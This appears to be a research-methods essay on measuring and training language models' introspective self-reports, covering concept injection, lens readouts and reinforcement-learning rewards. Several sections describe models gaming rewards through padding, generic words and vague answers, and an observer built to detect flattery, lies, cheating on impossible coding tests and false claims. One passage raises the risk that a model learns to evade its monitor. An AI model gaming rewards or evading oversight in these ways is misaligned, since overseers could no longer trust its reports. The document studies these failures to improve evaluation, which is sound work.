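Researchers can fairly compare a report with an earlier state, because attention gives a model access to earlier positions when it answers. Some states, such as confidence in an answer the model is still working out, may exist only after the question. Researchers then have to measure them during the answer, and should check that the measurement predicts something besides the answer itself.

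### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

When researchers inject a concept into a model, they know what they added and when, but they still have to decide what counts as the model noticing it. A small experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, posted on a forum, shows how much the results can depend on that decision.

An experimenter tested whether a model can report only the part of a concept that the J-lens can read. The experimenter split concept vectors into a lens part and a remainder, injected each at the same size, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The lens part was the component along the r strongest directions of the lens matrix, so the result could depend on the cut-off r.

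| Stage | Measure | Lens part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 concepts, r = 200 | Probability of "yes" | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| 16 concepts, r = 200 | Named the concept | Never | About half the time |
| After trying several cut-offs, r = 2,000 | Named the concept | 80% | 0% |

The hypothesis looked right with six concepts, but the result reversed with 16, and the probability of "yes" was also 0.046 lower for the lens part than for the remainder. The experimenter then injected random directions from within the lens's space, which gave a probability of "yes" between 0.077 and 0.095, compared with 0.038 for the lens parts of real concepts. A "yes" after a random injection could be a correct report that something had changed, but it can't show that the model recognized a concept.

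The experimenter therefore stopped using the probability of "yes", counted named concepts instead, and settled on the cut-off that gave the cleanest separation. Each change had a reason, but together they make the final result hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher compares two kinds of injection that don't really differ, using two measures at five cut-offs. If the ten tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. Tests on the same concepts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

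A gap of 80% to 0% is probably not just luck, but moving the cut-off also changed what the experiment tested. Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length in any 2,000 of them. At this cut-off, the lens part of the concept vectors had about 30% of their squared length. This is only slightly more than a random vector would have, so describing it as the part that the lens can read is somewhat overstated.

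The experimenter also combined the lens part of one concept with the remainder of another. In 12 trials, the model named a concept three times, always the one from the lens part. If the two concepts were equally likely to be named, this result would occur one time in eight. A better test would keep the measure and the cut-off fixed and repeat the comparison on new concepts.

The experiment also shows that the choice of reference can decide whether an answer is right. At the final cut-off, the model never named concepts injected through the remainder, while a natural language autoencoder named all of them from the activations. The model's denials were wrong when scored against the injected concept, but could count as correct if scored against what the lens can read. Researchers need to choose between these references before they see the answers.

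### Examples in the prompt

Researchers often include examples in a prompt to show what kind of report they want. An anonymous workshop submission, *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), found that such examples can make a report less accurate about the intervention it is supposed to describe.

The researchers made vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm. They added each vector to three open models and recorded how the models answered requests such as "Report your current inner condition in one short sentence". Then, with no vector active, they asked each model to predict what it would say under one of the vectors, such as joy. The prompt included four example answers the model had given under a different vector, such as anger.

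They scored each prediction by its "source pull":

source pull = F1(prediction, answer under the examples' vector) − F1(prediction, answer under the named vector)

F1 here measures shared words, excluding stop words, very short words and general emotion words. A positive score means the prediction is closer to the answer for the wrong vector. The last three rows of the table used a different answer format, so they are comparable only with each other.

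| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| From the wrong vector | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| From the wrong vector, unlabelled | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| From the wrong vector, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| From the wrong vector, labelled as the named one | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The examples moved all three models towards the wrong answers. Labelling the examples correctly and telling the models to ignore their content reduced this effect to nearly zero. But the models' predictions were poor even without examples. An answer actually produced under the named vector would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96, depending on the model, so there was little accurate reporting for the examples to make worse.

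The word count is also a weak measure here. In a case that the paper presents as typical of Llama, the pull was 0.087, and all of it seems to come from a contraction. The prediction began "I'm functioning within predetermined parameters", and the answer under the wrong vector began "I'm a computer program". Apart from the stop word "and", the two full texts share only the word "I'm", and the answer under the named vector used "I am" instead. In the most extreme case, however, the prediction copied a meaningful phrase about a mix of anxiety and excitement.

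The paper proposes that self-report tests should keep the intervention fixed and vary the examples. A model fails if its source pull is clearly above zero and passes if the 95% interval includes zero. This check is useful, but a model that always gives the same report would pass it. The paper uses every ordered pair of the four emotions, so each answer is right as often as it is wrong, and the average pull of a constant report is exactly zero. Models would also pass more easily in small studies, because the intervals are wider. The test therefore needs a separate measure of accuracy.

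It is also unclear whether the misleading examples would have as much effect on a model reporting its current state, such as one with the joy vector active. The models in this experiment had no vector in their activations when they answered, so they could only predict.

### Checking the reference before scoring

Agreement between two measurements is more convincing when they have different sources of error. The J-lens and the logit lens both use the unembedding matrix, so they can produce the same errors. Nanda suspects that natural language autoencoders and the J-lens also overlap, because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, though he still considers their agreement some evidence.

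An average of activations under known conditions is a better second measure. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the readout at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. Concept vectors made from differences in average activations worked at the same depths. Nanda considers this strong evidence because the method doesn't use the lens.

Causal tests are most useful when they measure an effect outside the self-report. If a probe measures wellbeing, steering the model along the probe's direction should change the tone of its ordinary replies as well as its rating, as Martorell and Bianchi found. If only the rating had changed, the probe might have been measuring a preference for high numbers.

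Random vectors show how large an effect any disturbance would have. They should be the same size as the real vector and, if the claim is about a particular part of the state, come from that part. There should also be many of them, because a probe direction that is no different from random ones has a 1 in 2 chance of producing the largest effect when compared with one random vector, but only a 1 in 21 chance when compared with 20.

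Besides the layer and the matching rules, researchers should fix the token position, injection strength, cut-off and number of trials in advance. The lens also has settings, such as how many prompts to average over and whether to take a mean or a median. Anthropic's researchers found fairly similar results across these choices, but they described the boundary they drew between layers that hold intermediate thoughts and layers that prepare the output as "somewhat post-hoc". When there is no clear reason to prefer one setting, researchers can calculate the score under every reasonable one and publish the full range.

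## What models learn when the score is used as a training reward

When a model hasn't been trained on a score, generic words and long answers raise that score only by accident. Once the score becomes the reward, training makes whatever raises it more common, whether or not the reports become more accurate. A scoring flaw that added a few points before training can therefore account for most of the score afterward.

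Most of the studies below use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### From one generic word to a constant report

Suppose researchers use recall as the reward in the example with 100 states, where each readout contains "thinking", "answer", "question" and seven words of its own. At first, the model says "thinking" in about half of its reports. Those reports score 0.1 higher than similar ones without it, whatever the state, so every training step makes the word more likely. A correct specific word also adds 0.1, but the model has to learn which words go with which state, so it will probably learn the generic words first. After that, the easiest way to raise the reward is to write longer reports, because wrong words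 don't lower recall.

The table shows the best a model could do under each reward with no access to its state.

| Reward | Best report without access to the state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | All 703 words | 1.00 |
| Precision | "thinking" | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | "thinking", "answer", "question" | 0.30 |
| Recall minus the shuffled baseline | Nothing beats an empty report | 0 |

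Jaccard similarity also discourages a model from adding other information it has. Once a report contains the three generic words, adding another word raises the expected score only if that word has more than a 3/14 (about 21%) chance of being correct.

Researchers can remove the credit for generic words by building the shuffled baseline into the reward. Comparing each answer with the group's average doesn't remove it, because all the answers in a group describe the same state. Even with the baseline, any word that is more likely than usual on that trial still earns credit. If half the prompts were about cooking and half about law, a model could read the topic from the prompt, list all 350 specific words for that topic, and earn 0.35, while two correct specific words would earn only 0.20. With a limit of two words per report, guessing from the topic would earn about 0.002, so the reward needs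 a length limit as well as a baseline.

No published study appears to have trained a model on the overlap between its self-reports and a lens readout. The closest case is *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trained a model to name emotions in its own words. The reward ignored synonyms, so repeating an idea was not penalized, while any additional emotion might match the reference. The model produced long lists of emotion words. To counter this, the researchers multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the number of words in the model's list and in the reference.

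Testing a score on existing answers may not reveal this kind of problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers and explain the choice, and rewarded them for making the same points as a human critic. They first tested several scores on 49 hand-labelled critiques. When GPT-5-mini compared the main points, recall and F1 were each correct on 42. They chose F1 for training, partly because recall tended to cause reward hacking, where models raised the reward without doing the task better.

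According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), early rewards based on shared words led models to write relevant words without fluent sentences, and rewards based on meaning greatly reduced the problem. But models can still game rewards based on meaning. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a judge checked generated scientific abstracts against eight required fields, such as the research area and the organism. One very short summary got 8 out of 8 because it mentioned something suitable for each field. Bazzani and Mossing had a similar problem when a judge's grades made their descriptions of activations vaguer.

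### Strict and soft rewards for predicting a word

A related experiment outside self-reporting shows that fixing one fault in a reward can cause the opposite fault. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about a story's next word without seeing that word. A judge model read only this reasoning and assigned a probability to each possible next word. The reward was the probability the judge assigned to the actual word. The researchers also trained baseline models with a stricter reward of 1 if the first token of the model's guess matched the actual word and 0 otherwise.

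The strict reward led the baseline models to name a few specific words instead of accounting for everything the text allowed. For "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the", the baseline offered only two words. The untrained model did the same, so in this case the strict reward may have preserved an existing tendency rather than created it.

To discourage this, Shen and colleagues added a penalty to their softer reward. The judge also predicted the next word from the story itself, and the model lost reward if its reasoning led the judge to different probabilities. People then compared four versions of a Qwen model on 150 texts and picked the best, with ties allowed.

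| Version | Most thorough reasoning | Best description of the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48% | 69% |
| Strict match | 25% | 67% |
| Judge's probability | 52% | 81% |
| Judge's probability with penalty | 83% | 41% |

The penalty made the reasoning more thorough but the descriptions too general. For the thunderstorm sentence, the model predicted nouns related to weather, outdoor activities, rolling things up or the speaker's surroundings. A self-report that general would be like describing an orange as "a concept". Accuracy alone wasn't enough to detect the narrow answers, because the strict baseline beat the version with the penalty on five of 12 next-word prediction tests.

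### Rewarding a model for naming what influenced it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a reward that gives no advantage to a model that always gives the same report. They inserted a random word or someone's opinion into multiple-choice questions, then checked whether the insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. For example, they might add "secretly" to a sentence about someone staying late at work, or add that a teacher believes the answer is C.

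This gives four possible outcomes. The letters stand for the number of trials with each one.

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | a (reward 1) | b (reward 0) |
| Insertion didn't change the answer | c (reward 0) | d (reward 1) |

The phi correlation between influence and mention is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

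The correlation is 1 if the model mentions every insertion that changed its answer and no others. In the formula, b and d are zero if the model always mentions the insertion, and a and c are zero if it never does. In both cases the top and bottom of the formula are zero, so the correlation is undefined. Cheah and colleagues count it as zero because neither strategy shows which insertions influenced the answer.

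The reward is simpler than phi because it depends only on whether influence and mention agree on one trial. If 10% of insertions changed the answer, a model that never mentioned them would earn an average reward of 0.9, even though its mentions would not correlate with influence. The researchers prevented this by using equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions, so that any fixed strategy earns an average of 0.5. If a model got 40 of 50 right in each group, its average reward would be 0.8 and its phi would be 0.6.

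Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on questions from two datasets. The table gives phi before and after training, on other questions from the same datasets and on questions from two datasets not used in training.

| Model and insertion | Same datasets, before | Same datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
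| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Training on opinions carried over to new datasets, especially in Qwen. Training on random words barely did, given margins of error of about 0.07. One likely reason the opinion training carried over is that the new datasets had new questions but used the same short list of opinion templates, about friends, colleagues, teachers and so on, so the models could use the phrases they had learned. A test with different wording and new sources of opinion, such as a neighbour, would show how much this mattered.

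In the paper's results table, Llama scored 0.178 on random words after training only on opinions. The paper reports this the other way round, as 0.178 on opinions after training only on random words, and suggests that Llama had partly learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But in the table, training on random words raised the opinions score only from 0.038 to 0.057. Training Qwen on opinions didn't improve its score on random words at all.

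Cheah and colleagues watched for two remaining hacks. A model could write less, to avoid mentioning an uninfluential word by mistake, or copy large parts of the prompt, to be sure of mentioning an influential one. They measured copying by an overlap ratio:

overlap ratio = number of different words shared with the prompt / length of the explanation

Explanations got shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. The overlap ratio didn't rise significantly when the model correctly mentioned an influential insertion, so there was no sign of wholesale copying.

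However, the ratio would hardly reveal one extra phrase in a long explanation, and some of the published examples contain such a phrase. In one, a colleague's opinion had changed Qwen's answer to a question about a cyclist. The trained model based its explanation on the cyclist's description and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned the full reward, although the explanation never says that the colleague affected the answer. The program detects mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word or for the source of the opinion, so it has the same weakness as any word match. Someone who knew how the model had been trained could still learn something from the mention, but an ordinary reader would think the model was merely agreeing with the colleague.

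The researchers also used the original model to determine which insertions were influential, and didn't repeat this after training. They didn't measure how much training changed the models' decisions, so an explanation could match the old label while misdescribing the trained model's decision.

### Training on answers that can be checked

Answers are harder to pad when the model must give a number instead of a paragraph. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained small Llama models to give that sentence's number. This training was supervised, so the models were taught the correct answer directly instead of being rewarded for their own attempts.

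| Llama 3.2 1B | Finding the altered sentence | Choosing the stronger injection |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |
| Before training | 9.6% | 30.2% |
| Trained to give the sentence number | 60.6% | 47.8% |
| Trained to name the concept as well | 55.5% | 52.2% |

The model was never trained to choose the stronger injection, so the paper treats the rise from 30.2% to 52.2% as evidence of a general ability. But 52.2% is barely better than guessing, and it comes from a different training run than the 60.6%. The starting score of 30.2% is also well below the 50% that a model would score by always choosing the same sentence, so unless some trials failed, the model tended to choose the weaker injection.

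These figures are averages over many layers and strengths. At the best setting, the model's accuracy on the comparison rose from 49.9% to 100%, so there was some transfer. But the model must have done worse than guessing at other settings, because the average was only 52.2%. In the larger 3B and 8B models, training raised accuracy at finding the sentence to 34.7% and 28.3%, but neither model beat guessing on the comparison in those runs.

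The evaluation held out 50 concepts but used the same prompt format and the same pool of 100 background sentences as training. The paper also reports each model's scores from the training epoch that did best in the evaluation, which may make the scores slightly too high.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, combined a checkable answer with a reward. They trained a model to simulate flips of named coins, each with its own bias, and then to state each coin's probability of heads. If the model had produced h heads in n flips and stated a probability p, its reward was the log-likelihood:

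h log p + (n − h) log(1 − p)

The reward is highest when p = h/n, so being vague doesn't help. On ten coins left out of this training stage, the R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Always stating the average would give an R² of zero. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten. With so few coins, all these figures are imprecise.

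In this experiment, Pres and colleagues rewarded only the stated probabilities. If they had also rewarded the flips, the model could have become perfectly consistent by making every coin land heads and saying so. Similarly, a model rewarded for agreement between its report and a readout of its internal state could learn to change that state.

### What the oversight tests hold out

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also trained its observer on answers checked against behaviour. In the supervised stage, the observer predicted features of the assistant's replies to ordinary prompts and answered questions about replies shaped by hidden instructions, such as a persona. In the reinforcement learning stage, it answered multiple-choice questions about the assistant's replies and predicted how often a behaviour would occur after a change to the prompt. The reward for predicting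 a rate p when the measured rate was y was 1 − (p − y)².

The observer's mean AUROC of 0.907 comes from five evaluations whose prompts and tasks differed from those used in training. The table shows what was new in each.

| Evaluation | Items | What the training left out | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1,500 | Moral dilemmas where a user's opinion may have changed the verdict | 0.863 |
| Lies under pressure | 146 | Science questions where a harmful purpose may have led to a false answer | 0.814 |
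| Cheating on coding tasks | 40 | Actions that may exploit impossible software tests | 0.985 |
| False claims | 400 | Chats where the assistant may falsely claim to be human or to have run code | 0.984 |
| Value leakage | 262 | Estimates that may shift when, for example, a donation depends on them | 0.890 |

The subjects weren't all completely new, because some of the hidden instructions in training involved deliberate dishonesty and some of the questions were about truthfulness. All the evaluations also concern the same assistant, so they don't test whether an observer could report on a model it wasn't trained to describe. The coding test has only 40 items, so its result of 0.985 is uncertain.

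The 0.907 is also weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. It comes from the probabilities the observer gave to fixed answers without reasoning first, and supervised training alone had already reached about the same level. Reinforcement learning improved the observer from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned first, but a separate model reading the transcripts scored 0.822. The researchers didn't score free-form answers, so we don't know whether those were as accurate.

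Training the observer also changed the assistant, because the two share weights. When the researchers sampled new replies, only 70% of the behaviour-prediction labels and 34% of the hidden-instruction labels still applied. They report no comparable figures for the original assistant, so some of this mismatch may be ordinary variation between samples. They recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

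### Separating the reward from the final test

Testing a model on new words can reveal whether it has memorized the words it was trained on. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Self-Prediction*, a student project by York, Sauers and colleagues, rewarded a model for turning a word into numbers from which a copy of the model could recover it. The score rose by 0.367 on words like those in training but by only 0.078 on 358 held-out words. The two groups of words started with very different scores, so the gains may not be strictly comparable.

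To expose filler, the final test needs a different matching method. New vocabulary isn't enough, because "thinking" matches just as often when the concept is new. Pres and colleagues changed the method in a second experiment, in which they trained a model to describe which requests it would refuse. Copies of the model set the reward by judging whether its replies followed its stated rules. In the final test, a separate model used those rules to predict refusals of new requests, and the accuracy of its predictions rose from 36% to 92%.

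For self-reports, researchers could vary both the vocabulary and the matching method:

| | Matching used in the reward | Different matching |
|---|---|---|
| Training concepts | A | B |
| New concepts | C | D |

Researchers should score the model in all four cells before and after training. If it improves only in A and B, it has probably memorized the training concepts, and if it improves only in A and C, it has probably learned to exploit the matching rule. Improvement in D is the best evidence that its reports have gotten better.

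One possible version would work like this:

1. Split the concepts into training, design and test sets, keeping related words together.
2. Reward overlap with a J-lens readout on the training concepts, with a strict word limit and the shuffled baseline included in the reward.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and switch it on only while the model writes its report. The original weights then produce the state, so training can't change it.
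4. During training, use the design concepts to track how long the reports are, how many different words they contain, and how they score under a second method, such as a judge. Stop if the reward keeps rising while the second score doesn't.
5. For the final test, inject the test concepts without changing the text, and end the injection before the report begins. Ask the model to choose the concept from a list of close neighbours, which needs no judge. Include trials with no injection and an option for "nothing".

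The final test needs a third method because using the second score to decide when to stop is a mild form of training on it. The test also uses a different reference, so a model could fail it despite having learned to report ordinary states. Scoring the test concepts against J-lens readouts as well would help show whether the new words or the new reference caused a failure.
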